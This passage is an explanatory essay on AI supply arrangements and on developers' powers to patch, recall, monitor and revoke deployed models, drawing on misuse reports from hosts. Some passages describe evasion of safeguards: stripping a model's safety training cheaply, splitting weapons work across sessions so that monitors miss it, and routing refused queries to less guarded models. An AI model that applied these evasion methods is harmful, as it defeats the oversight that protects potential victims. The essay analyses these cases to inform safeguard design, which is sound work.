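# Leasing, subscription, sale or open release and who keeps control of deployed AI

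## Ways of supplying AI and the powers each leaves the developer

A company can run an AI system on its own servers and charge for access, rent out a machine that contains it, license a copy for the customer's own computers, or build it into a product and sell the product outright. It can also publish the system for anyone to download. Each method leaves the developer with a different degree of control once people have started to use the system. That control consists of the powers to patch a faulty system, recall it, monitor its use, and revoke someone's access to it.

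Makers of cars, medical devices and software have long had to work out what they can still do about a product after releasing it. Developers of AI face the same problem because testing before release misses a good deal. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for responding to incidents with advanced models, gives several reasons for this, including that nobody can test every use in advance and that later inventions, such as ways of letting a model operate other software, can make it more capable than it was at release.

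### Weights and the machine they run on

The core of a modern AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who holds the file and has enough computing power can run the model. The holder can also copy the file, pass it on, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples.

Shevlane (2022) pointed out in *Structured Access* that weights are both information, which people can inspect and share, and, on the right computer, a tool. A developer who keeps the weights on a server can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Publishing only part of the information does not achieve this. When Microsoft researchers published a chatbot named DialoGPT, they withheld the code that produces text because the chatbot's answers were often offensive. Users then either got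 no text at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole chatbot.

A developer's control over a model depends heavily on where the weights run. If they run on the developer's servers, every request passes through a machine that the developer can inspect, reprogram or switch off. If they run on a customer's machine, the developer can do only what the customer or the machine's design allows.

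### Five arrangements

Researchers usually sort the options by how open a model is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, sets out seven levels of access. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. At the second, people can use it only through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney v7. At the third, other programs can call it (Anthropic's Claude 4), and at the fourth, customers can also fine-tune it through the developer's own interface (OpenAI's GPT-5). At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. The two most open levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. The fifth level matters most for control, because at every more closed level the weights stay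 with the developer.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, object that a scale of this kind measures only what is available. Whether people can use a model also depends on things such as hardware, skill and documentation. At early 2025 prices, the chips needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, cost at least $200,000 even with the weights compressed, not including the servers. A small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. Users who cannot afford the hardware may rent machines or use a copy hosted by another company. That company can then monitor and block them much as the developer of a hosted model could, because these powers belong to whoever runs the model, even if someone else trained it.

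Both schemes concern models, but much AI reaches people inside machines or as a private copy under licence. Including these gives five arrangements.

Customers who subscribe to a model or reach it through a programming interface (a channel that lets one program send requests to another) use a hosted model and never possess it. Midjourney and Claude are both supplied this way. Solaiman and colleagues note that the provider can check each user's identity, limit their use and block them at any time. The provider can also change the model without telling anyone.

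Under a lease, the customer uses a machine that the supplier still owns. Companies have recently begun renting out humanoid robots. The Chinese maker Agibot announced a rental programme for 17 markets in 2026, at prices from 899 euros a day, according to BGR's *Agibot Launches Humanoid Robot Rental Program* (2026). A platform named Qingtian Zu offers a basic humanoid for about 3,000 yuan ($428) a day and a dancing one for about 5,000 yuan, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai launches nation's first open robot leasing platform* (2025). If a rental platform owns robots that another company makes, the platform has ownership while the maker has the technical knowledge.

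Under the third arrangement, the customer runs a licensed copy of the software on its own premises. The American robot maker Boston Dynamics offers both this arrangement and hosting for Orbit, which is an application for working with robots, not a large language model. Customers can use Orbit in the company's cloud or on a server at their own site, called the Site Hub. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes the two versions as largely the same. The company runs the cloud version, while the customer's administrators decide when to update the on-site version and can cut its server off from outside networks entirely.

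A maker can also sell a product containing AI outright and continue to send it software updates, as with cars that have driver-assistance software. Shevlane explains that a self-driving vehicle must run its AI on board because it may not always have a strong internet connection, though the maker can embed the software in hardware that the owner will find hard to access.

Finally, a developer can publish the weights. The result is usually called an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating the term as a synonym for "open source", because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Some also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with Llama, but the model still runs for users who ignore them.

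### Patching, recall, monitoring and revocation

The host of a model can correct a fault once, on its own servers, and every user gets the correction from their next request onwards. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues observe, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Solaiman and colleagues list two benefits of running a model locally: the user always has the same version and depends on nobody outside. Keeping the same version helps a researcher repeat an experiment, but it hinders a developer trying to remove a dangerous flaw.

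Monitoring is the supplier's ability to see how people use a deployed system and how the system behaves. It also lets the supplier enforce its rules. When OpenAI first offered its language model GPT-3 through a programming interface, it considered some uses safe, such as extracting keywords, forbade others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. Shevlane noted that the company could enforce these rules because it could watch incoming requests and block people who broke them. A developer has no direct way to monitor or block people who run a local copy.

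Revocation means ending a user's access to a system or permission to use it. Access to a hosted model can also be restricted by degrees. O'Brien and colleagues list blocking particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, removing features, forbidding certain applications and shutting the model down. In their hypothetical scenario, a company finds that agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. It cuts the number of requests per hour for everybody except customers on a prepared list, which includes emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues note that such selective limits require all traffic to pass through a single access point. They exclude open-source models from their plan because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable there.

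A supplier of installed copies can keep some control by using a software key that expires. In principle, the copy stops working unless the supplier renews the key, even if the supplier cannot reach the machine. Shevlane rates such keys as probably less secure than control through a server. An expiring key also stops good and bad uses together, on a date set long before anyone knew of a problem.

Recall means getting copies already in use repaired, disabled or returned. People easily confuse it with withdrawal, which means stopping further supply. The European Commission's edition of *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once deployers (the organisations that use it) have it. It defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the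 market. Both definitions are worded the same in the amended *Article 3* of 2026. The Act's definition of recall does not include repair, so a fix sent to a million devices is a recall in the broader sense used for consumer products but another kind of corrective measure under the Act.

For a hosted model, there is little difference between ending supply to new customers and disabling the model for existing ones. Switching off the developer's server does both, because the model runs only there. This holds only while the developer has the sole copies. If a partner company also holds the weights, someone has to switch off the partner's servers too, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over such partnerships.

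In every other arrangement, ending new supply does not stop the systems already in use. A robot company that stops signing new leases still has robots on building sites. A carmaker can halt production of a faulty car while the ones it has sold stay on the road with the same fault. A supplier of installed copies can stop selling the product, but the customer's server will keep running it. Developers have the least control over open weights, because they can ask hosting sites to take the file down but cannot reach the copies people have already saved.

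### Reach, contract and law

A supplier's power over a deployed system can come from technical access, contract or law, and suppliers often have some of these without the others. Technical access lets the supplier change, observe or stop the system without anyone's help. A contract gives it promises that bind only the customer who made them. The law gives it ownership rights, which also bind people outside the contract, and any powers and duties created by statute. These legal rights depend partly on whether the system is licensed or sold.

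Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot shows that a supplier's contractual rights can far exceed its practical control. Under the December 2025 version of the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease*, the robot remains the company's sole property. The customer may not take it apart, or alter it without written consent. The customer must also leave all repairs to the company or an authorised affiliate, and admit the company's inspectors on ten days' written notice. The software licence lasts only as long as the lease. If the customer defaults, the company may cancel the lease and repossess the robot wherever it is.

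A customer can, however, keep the robot off every outside network. The company's security paper says that Spot can work in complete isolation. The customer's administrator chooses when to install updates, and the company sends none over the air. The company uses its remote service channel only with notice and consent, and customers can block it without affecting the robot's operation. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* says that the robot automatically sends performance data to the company when online, unless the customer turns this off; an isolated robot sends nothing. To patch an isolated robot, the owner has to either persuade the customer to install the patch or retrieve the robot.

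The customer's control is also limited, because Spot runs only software that carries the company's cryptographic signature. The customer can refuse a patch but cannot run one of its own. The robot's annual licence, which Heavy Equipment Guide reported a connected Spot can fetch for itself, may give the company further control. If the software needs a current licence to run, the company could disable the robot by withholding renewal, though only once the existing licence expired.

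Knowing who owns a machine reveals little about who can change it. A carmaker that sells a car outright no longer has title to it. The maker cannot repossess the car or inspect it on ten days' notice, and the owner may sell it to a stranger who has no agreement with the maker. But if the car receives updates over the mobile network, the maker may still be able to change how the driver-assistance system behaves, or switch a feature off, overnight. Whether it is entitled to do so depends on the terms of sale and the law of the country, so its technical control can exceed its legal rights.

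Boston Dynamics also began selling Spot online in June 2020, for just under $75,000. *Dog-like robots now on sale in the US* (The Star, 2020) reported that buyers had to agree not to arm the robot. That condition depends on the buyer keeping a promise. The lease similarly bans using the robot as a weapon, but it also lets the company take the robot away.

A host can always cut off a customer whose business has come to depend on the model, but without a contract that allows this, it may face a lawsuit, or hesitate in an emergency for fear of one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers include in their contracts the right to restrict or shut down a model.

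### The usual starting point

*AI Lifecycle Transfer of Governance & Risk Control from Seller to Buyer*, a public comment to NIST, the American standards agency, sets out a common view of how control passes at a sale. On this view, after deployment the buyer has full control of monitoring and use, and the seller keeps control of updates and of the decision to retire the system. This is about right for ordinary business software, but it doesn't distinguish writing an update from getting it installed, which are separate in Spot's case. The table below allows for that difference and gives the ordinary presumption for each arrangement, which the facts of a particular product or the behaviour of its users may well overturn.

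| Arrangement | Patch | Recall | Monitor | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model (subscription or programming interface) | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, by the same act as withdrawal | Yes, requests pass through the developer's servers | Yes, for one user or for all |
| Leased machine | Strong right; reach depends on a connection or on the customer | Yes, by taking the machine back | When connected, or by inspection | Yes, by ending the lease, if need be by repossession |
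| Installed copy under licence | Developer writes the patch, customer installs it | Only with the customer's help | Only what the customer agrees to send | By ending the licence; an expiring key may enforce it |
| Sold product with an update channel | Yes, while the product is connected and the maker supports it | By remote update, or by asking owners to bring the product in | Often, if the product reports back | Often possible technically; the right is doubtful |
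| Open-weight model | Developer can publish a new version, which users may ignore | No | No, for copies that others run | No, apart from suing over licence terms |

Supporters of keeping AI on the developer's servers want all four powers to stay with someone who can use them quickly. Supporters of selling it think people should own and control the machines they depend on. Supporters of releasing the weights accept that the developer loses nearly all four powers so that everyone is free to study, adapt and run the model without asking permission.

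## The case for keeping AI on the developer's servers

Testing misses some faults and harmful uses of AI, which come to light only after release. Someone then has to notice the problem and be able to act on it, and supporters of hosting want that to be the company that runs the model. Their argument assumes only that developers will make mistakes and should be able to correct them.

### Structured access

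In 2022, Shevlane named this approach "structured access". The developer lets people use a model through an interaction it controls, so that they cannot use the model harmfully or remove its restrictions. This involves deciding who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, but that would also make the model useless to a medical student. It could instead vet its users and turn away those who plan to use the model for diagnosis. The developer also has to stop users from retraining the model, or building their own version, without the restrictions. Hosting the model prevents much of this automatically, since users have no file to alter.

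Shevlane compared keeping AI on the developer's servers to the way laboratories print DNA to order. The laboratories screen each order because a customer could in theory use a sequence to make a biological weapon. The laboratory keeps the printer and sends honest customers only the DNA they ordered.

Giving the weights to even a few trustworthy people would leave the developer with less control than keeping them on its own servers. Those people might pass the file on, and the developer could not take it back if the model later proved more dangerous than it had seemed.

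In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list seven things a host can do: monitor use, limit how often people send requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all seven powers over any copy that someone downloads. Toh and Jain add that safety tests apply only to the exact model tested. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing, and the developer's test results were of little use in judging the altered version. Other researchers did something similar to a hosted model through its provider's fine-tuning service, but the provider could detect the attack and cut off the attacker.

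Toh and Jain would leave small teaching models open to download, ask users of stronger research models to register, and keep only the most capable systems off public download sites. Their paper is an argument about what hosts could do. Most of the evidence on hosts' actual practice comes from the companies themselves.

### How a host watches for misuse

A developer that hosts its AI first needs records of how it is used. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, keeps its most capable models' prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default, according to its *Covered Models*. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them.

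Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, check requests and answers as they pass and can block them. A classifier that checks only one exchange at a time is easy to evade. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might well ask either question, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. The host can connect them only if it still has the first when the second arrives.

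When something looks wrong, human investigators take over. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they work out what the user was doing, identify the user if the evidence allows, close the accounts, and use what they learned to improve the safeguards. Their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the application suggested that the researchers were civilians, while the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform serving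 dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and other AI companies.

As a last step, the developer can change a hosted model's safeguards for every user at once, although a faulty update would spread just as quickly. After finding several weapons projects, Anthropic introduced new classifiers for requests about high-yield explosives and weapons development. None of these steps works for a copy inside a network that the developer cannot see into, such as a closed military network.

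### What monitoring has found

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the about 20 months to October 2025. Anthropic has analysed 832 of the accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those it knew enough about to study the attackers' techniques.

The numbers are much larger for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects when a rival does it secretly and through fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI laboratories. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba alone.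 Because these figures reflect a commercial grievance as well as a safety problem, they should not be added to the cases of hacking and fraud.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. The actors ranged from suspected state spies to a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

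Two cases support the claim that a host needs to look across conversations. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. They talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and showed neither the deception nor how the studio made money. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. By the time Anthropic banned the group, it had also built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

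Anthropic more often reports how long a campaign lasted than how long it took to detect, but the durations give some indication of how quickly monitoring catches people. One group of extortionists ran attacks for about three weeks on a stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the host. The French-speaking activist worked for a month on stolen keys. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Yet one of the extortionists' break-ins went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so closing an account after three weeks may protect later victims but comes too late for the first.

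Monitoring seems to work better against propaganda, because propagandists often use AI to plan a campaign before anyone sees it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, whose posts attracted little or no attention. It is hard to credit the bans with this, because a propaganda campaign can fail without anyone stopping it. Anthropic says it stopped a French advertising agency's network of fake news sites before it had built an audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles, most of which drew little visible response. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity.

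Anthropic found only one case of misuse, a distillation case, involving its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That is encouraging, but the models had little time to attract the kind of misuse that took months to build up on older models. Anthropic released them only in June 2026 and had to disable both on 12 June under a government order.

### The limits of the misuse reports

These reports cover only the misuse that one company caught on its own service. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and says that they are not typical. The reports don't show what share of misuse the company detects. If it closes twice as many accounts next year, misuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved.

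Outsiders also supplied some of the best leads. Anthropic learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation into a Cambodian fraud ring that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Once alerted, the hosts could search their records and close the accounts, which the developer of a downloaded model could not have done. But these cases are better evidence that hosts can act on a warning than that they can detect misuse themselves.

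A host also can't see much of what happens after an answer leaves its servers. One romance scam that OpenAI shut down seemed to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI based those estimates mainly on what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT and could not verify them. In an earlier report, from June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it is only one part of the AI world.

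### False alarms

A host that blocks suspicious requests will block some innocent ones. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The company offered these complaints as proof that the safeguards were strong, but the same safeguards can leave a biologist's legitimate question unanswered.

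Biology is especially difficult because the same experiment can serve a vaccine or a weapon. In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a customer's complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The aim was to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system and show that deleting one made the virus less harmful. The same knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to keep or strengthen those genes. The classifiers allowed the request. A stricter setting would have blocked it, but would also have blocked a good deal of ordinary medical research.

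Human review can correct some of these errors. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. An automatic ban on these institutions would therefore have blocked mostly harmless work.

Anthropic concluded that classifiers alone cannot separate good from bad uses in such fields, and that it should offer advanced biological abilities only to users it has checked. This is the kind of user vetting Shevlane described. It should mean fewer refusals for researchers at recognised institutions, but it may well mean more for independent scientists and those in countries that Anthropic does not serve.

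### Users who come back or go elsewhere

Closing an account is a weak punishment when the user can open another. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days of the May ban and was soon using new identities. The operator also changed the software to send biology questions to other companies' models, which were more likely to answer them. Each new version was tested before release with questions that Claude normally refuses, and it failed if any of them reached Claude.

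Other users made similar choices. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up, and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a banned influence operation, probably Russian, had returned and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement also asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but OpenAI later saw progress reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

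OpenAI knew about that campaign only because the same user kept asking ChatGPT to edit those reports. This is a fair point in favour of hosting, because even when a refusal does not prevent harm, the host may learn something it can pass on to the intended victims or to governments. The advantage disappears when people run a model themselves, and OpenAI says that this Chinese programme emphasised locally run models.

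Another reply is that safeguards push people towards worse tools. The bird flu researcher could get help only from Anthropic's weakest class of models, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic judged that this help was mainly clerical assistance with data and study design. This defence is sound as long as the remaining tools are much weaker. If another provider offers an equally capable model with fewer checks, the first provider's safeguards mostly drive customers away.

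Toh and Jain therefore want public regulators, rather than individual companies, to decide who may use the most capable systems. They accept that weights will sometimes leak and that some developers will publish theirs anyway. They expect their scheme to make the spread of dangerous models rarer and more expensive, but not to end it.

### Contracts that forbid keeping data

Many business customers, such as banks, hospitals and law firms with duties of confidentiality, have good reasons not to let an AI company store their conversations. Under a zero data retention agreement, the host keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. But the host then lacks the records it needs to connect one suspicious request with another.

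When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it decided it could no longer offer zero-retention agreements for its most capable models. It would keep all traffic to them for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis for business customers, the rule overrode agreements already in force.

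In the June statement, Anthropic said it did not believe any developer could yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. It tried to ensure that a jailbreak would either unlock very little or take great effort to find, and it relied on monitoring to catch the ones that worked. It kept the data so it could study those jailbreaks and fix the weaknesses they exposed. The company admitted that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it called the rule essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, but a real risk to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

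OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it announced Private Safety Processing, which it describes in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations, which stay on computers the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the conversations itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer held. If the system detects a danger, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the text. It can act against the account on that basis, and the customer may appeal and choose to hand over more information.

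Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement less than three months after introducing it, under pressure from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* introduced the replacement, which followed discussions with more than 100 organisations, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warning to the customer, whose staff then investigate. The Stack pointed out that monitoring was still compulsory and that customers had gained control over where and how to store the data.

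Banks had a practical reason to want their own staff to do the reviewing, since rules often restrict who may see legal advice or unpublished financial information. The arrangement should also work well against a thief using a bank's stolen key, because the bank wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It is less reassuring if the customer is the one misusing the model. Studying jailbreaks was one of the main reasons for keeping the data, and the arrangement presumably makes that harder, because the successful prompt is now in the customer's storage and Anthropic's researchers may need the customer's cooperation to read it.

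According to Anthropic, the 30-day retention rule was still the default for Fable 5 and its successors in November 2026. But while it introduced the new system in stages, eligible customers could use these models for their own internal business with no retention. Real-time classifiers still applied to them, and Anthropic could withdraw the exemption. Anthropic had called stored records essential in August, and may have exempted these customers because it judged them to be low risks. The exemption also supports its own warning that a single developer would find the rule hard to sustain while a competitor offered something more convenient.

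The rule also had a gap from the start, because it covered only the newest and most capable models. The chikungunya platform had used a zero-retention service to hide its users' conversations, and they kept reaching Claude through such services after the ban. This is the clearest example of someone exploiting zero retention, but Anthropic says the biological cases involved none of the Fable or Mythos models, so the 30-day rule did not apply.

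### Privacy

Shevlane ended his 2022 chapter by asking how a host could check that users followed the rules while respecting their privacy. He thought this was possible but left the details to others.

Anthropic's misuse report shows how much a host can learn about people who never agreed to deal with it. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for training. While investigating, Anthropic came across an engineer's internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies, as well as login details for a Russian government database. The people who wrote these requests did not know that Anthropic was receiving them. If the accusation is right, the blame lies with the companies that forwarded the requests.

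Anthropic regards this kind of knowledge as a public benefit and suggests that early warning of dangerous research could help governments act. A customer abroad may see it as an American company gathering intelligence on foreign institutions. Governments can also request data that a host has stored, and Anthropic publishes regular reports on these requests.

Hosts reply that they limit who sees the records and for how long. Anthropic says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission. Under OpenAI's new system, staff cannot read a customer's text even after a warning. The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them.

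The strongest of these protections are for organisations. Axios noted that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover people with free or ordinary paid ChatGPT accounts. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a divorce therefore has less protection than a bank that asks it to summarise a contract, and cannot negotiate for more.

### Who sets the rules

Hosting also gives a few companies a great deal of power. Forrester's analysts observed that Anthropic decides how sensitive Fable 5's safeguards are, and therefore what counts as acceptable risk for customers around the world, without real public oversight.

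Shevlane anticipated the complaint and doubted that giving everyone the weights would solve it. Each person could use the model as they liked but would have no say over how anyone else used it. The benefits also might not go to the weak. He observed that anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to use them. Similarly, an employer can put AI surveillance software on its workers' computers, but a worker cannot demand to use it on the boss.

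This is a good answer to people who assume that wide distribution makes power more equal, but a weaker defence of leaving the decisions to the host. Shevlane himself wanted governments or independent bodies to set standards for access and make developers admit outside researchers, though he presented these as future possibilities. Without such oversight, users who disagree with a host's decision can only appeal to the company that made it or switch to another provider.

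## The case for selling AI to its users

Supporters of selling AI want customers who disagree with a host to be able to own a copy instead. The supplier would have no more say over that copy than a publisher has over a book on someone's shelf. An owner could repair the model or hire someone to repair it, resell it, use it in private, and keep the same version for as long as it was useful. The owner could also keep using it after a dispute with the supplier or the supplier's government.

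Some of these benefits don't require ownership. A bank that runs a licensed copy on an isolated server already has privacy and a stable version. Resale, repair and the right to keep the copy depend much more on the law.

### What people think they are buying

Most people believe they own the digital goods they pay for. For *What We Buy When We Buy Now*, Perzanowski and Hoofnagle showed an imitation online shop to 1,299 US internet users in 2016. Of the 333 who saw an e-book, album or film with a "Buy Now" button, 83% thought they would own it and 86% thought they could keep it for as long as they wanted. More than 40% thought they could lend it or give it away. Sellers' terms nearly always forbid this, but only 14 of the 970 people who saw digital goods opened the terms.

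Changing the button from "Buy Now" to "License Now" didn't improve people's understanding of their rights. On a seven-question test, people who saw "Buy Now" gave 2.45 correct answers on average, and those who saw "License Now" gave 2.27. A short list of what buyers could and could not do raised the average to 3. People who saw a paperback, CD or disc averaged 4.7.

Manne and Turkewitz (2017), in *Understanding ownership and property in the Digital Age*, called the two professors' thesis simplistic and complained that they had never asked what it means to own something. The complaint has some merit. Only 16% of the "Buy Now" group thought they could resell their purchase, so most of those who said they owned it cannot have meant that they had all of an owner's usual rights. But buyers' belief that they could keep their purchase doesn't depend on any theory of property, and under many sellers'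 terms it was wrong.

The survey covered books, music and films, so its findings may not apply to a hospital buying an AI system, which will read the contract more carefully than someone buying an album. But the seller's continuing connection to the product does carry over to AI. Perzanowski and Hoofnagle point out that the seller of a digital product keeps a power over it that no bookshop had. Amazon used that power in 2009 to delete novels from its customers' reading devices. A car or household robot with an update channel gives its maker a similar power over something much more expensive. Perzanowski and Schultz, in *The End of Ownership*, accept that digital goods are convenient and flexible, but want buyers to know what they give up in return.

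### Repair and a version that stays the same

The American armed forces have owned equipment without the means to maintain it. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, that found the Army and Air Force lacked rights to the technical data for several systems, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter. This made it harder for them to change their maintenance plans to save money. A customer also can't seek competing bids for work that only the original maker can do. Trope thinks this history influenced the Defense Department's August 2025 guide to buying AI, under which the department seeks the rights to maintain, repair and upgrade a system with or without its developer.

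To repair a model, its owner can fine-tune the weights or put a classifier in front of them, but may need the developer's training data and tests to find out why the model fails. The owner also has to retest the repaired model because, as Toh and Jain observed, safety results apply only to the exact model tested.

Buyers may also want a model that does not change, known as version pinning. A company that uses a model to sort insurance claims will have written its instructions to suit how that model responds and checked the results against old claims. If the host replaces the model, the same instructions may produce different decisions. The company then has to repeat its checks, and it may first learn of the change from customers' complaints.

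A host can offer pinning by keeping old versions available, and a contract can require it to give notice before retiring one. This will satisfy many customers. But the host has to pay to keep an old model running for a shrinking number of users, and will eventually want to stop. A customer with its own copy can decide for itself how long to keep using the model.

### Independence from a supplier or a country

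Computer Weekly's *AI without borders*, an opinion article by a technology executive, urges companies to own their models so that they are not "bound by someone else's roadmap". The executive wants them to train models on their own data, run them on machines they control, and decide when to update or retire them. This would also keep confidential data away from outside suppliers. The executive does not expect companies to build large language models from scratch, which would cost billions.

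The argument relies on comparisons, such as one with the many companies that outsourced their websites in the 1990s and later brought them back in-house. The executive gives no figures showing that companies with their own models do better. "Own" is also imprecise, because a company could do everything on the list with weights it had only licensed.

Customers who stay with a host can get some protection from their contracts. *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, accepts that customers often cannot take the provider's model with them. It recommends that they demand a transition period, help for whoever replaces the provider, and copies of their prompts, test sets and logs. With these, a customer can prepare another model to do the job of the one it loses, which makes its threat to leave more believable when prices rise.

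Governments have a similar worry about foreign suppliers. The American order that made Anthropic disable its two most capable models in June 2026 probably strengthened it. A foreign hospital with its own copy of a model could keep working under such an order, but it would still need people to maintain the model and chips to run it, and few countries make those chips. A national copy therefore gives a country time to find an alternative, but is less useful as a permanent substitute for foreign suppliers.

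### The first-sale doctrine and *Vernor v. Autodesk*

Copyright gives an author control over the distribution of copies. Under the first-sale doctrine, that control ends for a particular copy once the author sells it, and the new owner may resell it without permission. The US Supreme Court established this in 1908, after a publisher printed a notice in a book warning shops that selling it for less than a dollar would infringe copyright. The court held that the publisher's right covered only the first sale, and Congress wrote the doctrine into law the following year.

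The first-sale doctrine protects someone who owns a copy but not someone who only licenses it, so software companies have a good reason to license their products rather than sell them. Autodesk, which makes the design program AutoCAD, successfully relied on this distinction in *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

Autodesk let a customer upgrade ten copies of an old version of AutoCAD for $495 each, when a new licence cost $3,750, on condition that it destroyed the old discs. The customer instead sold the discs, with the activation codes written on the box, to Timothy Vernor, an eBay seller, at an office sale. Autodesk complained to eBay each time Vernor listed a copy, and eBay eventually suspended his account for a month. Vernor, who had never agreed to Autodesk's licence, asked the courts to declare that he could resell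 the discs.

The lower court agreed with him, because Autodesk's customers could keep their copies indefinitely. The appeals court reversed the decision. It held that a software user is a licensee, and not an owner, where the copyright owner

1. specifies that it is granting a licence,
2. significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software, and
3. imposes notable restrictions on its use.

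Autodesk had done all three. Its customers could not modify the software, use it outside the Western Hemisphere, or transfer it without Autodesk's consent. Since the original customer had never owned the discs, Vernor could not own them either.

The people who bought AutoCAD from Vernor also infringed copyright when they installed it. A computer has to copy a program into its memory to run it, and American law lets the owner of a copy do this freely, but a licensee may do it only under the licence. If the judges had decided that Autodesk sold the discs, the company could still have sued its customer for breaking their agreement, but it would have had no copyright claim against Vernor.

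The court found serious arguments on both sides. Autodesk said that restricting resale allowed it to charge students less than businesses and to pursue pirates. eBay argued that second-hand markets give people cheaper copies, and the American Library Association argued that resale keeps works available after the publisher has lost interest in them. The court considered itself bound by its earlier decisions and left any change to Congress.

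### The opposite result in Europe

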